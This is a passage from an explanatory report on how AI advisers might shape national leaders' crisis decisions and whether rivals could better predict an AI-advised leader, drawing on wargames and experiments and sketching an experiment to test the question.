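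Slovic and Lin also argue that an immediate goal, such as saving troops, can crowd out all of a leader's other concerns. An AI adviser that kept returning to that goal would make the leader easier to predict, and his threats more believable wherever American soldiers were at risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses less concern about the machines, but its title also identifies humans as the danger.

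Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could widen a leader's thinking. An assistant could argue against the option everyone prefers, or check that the group has considered the main alternatives. It might counter the habit of fixing on the first option raised. They say this works only if people don't trust the system too much. One of their experts compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, whom junior officials would hesitate to contradict.

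They also expect the agency that builds the system to gain influence, and think it will most likely be the Defense Department, because it has the most money. Even a rival without access to any model might then expect more military advice than before. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest training would help, since the people who knew the most about AI were not the most likely to defer to it.

### Whether rivals can read an advised leader

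No published study appears to have measured whether an adversary finds a leader easier to read because the leader takes AI advice. The nearest evidence concerns AI that decides or acts for the other side. In Carnegie's workshop, experts received intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed the people. They could no longer tell whether a person or a machine was behind China's moves, and found its intentions very hard to interpret. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate for the accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon was AI-enabled than when only a human operator was involved. In CSIS's game, players who knew less about a rival's AI probed more. All three findings suggest that AI makes a state harder to read or its mistakes harder to forgive,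 but none tests the effect of advice to a leader who keeps the final say.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. One team would play a government, with or without an AI adviser, and a second team would forecast its moves. Some forecasters would not know about the adviser, some would know it existed, and some would have a copy. If a copy raised correct forecasts from 50% to 71%, as in the earlier invented example, about 80 independent forecasts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If it raised them only to 55%, researchers would need more than 1,500 in each group, far more than any wargame with experts could provide. They would also have to record how often the forecasters conceded, because a rival who predicts a leader correctly may still concede.
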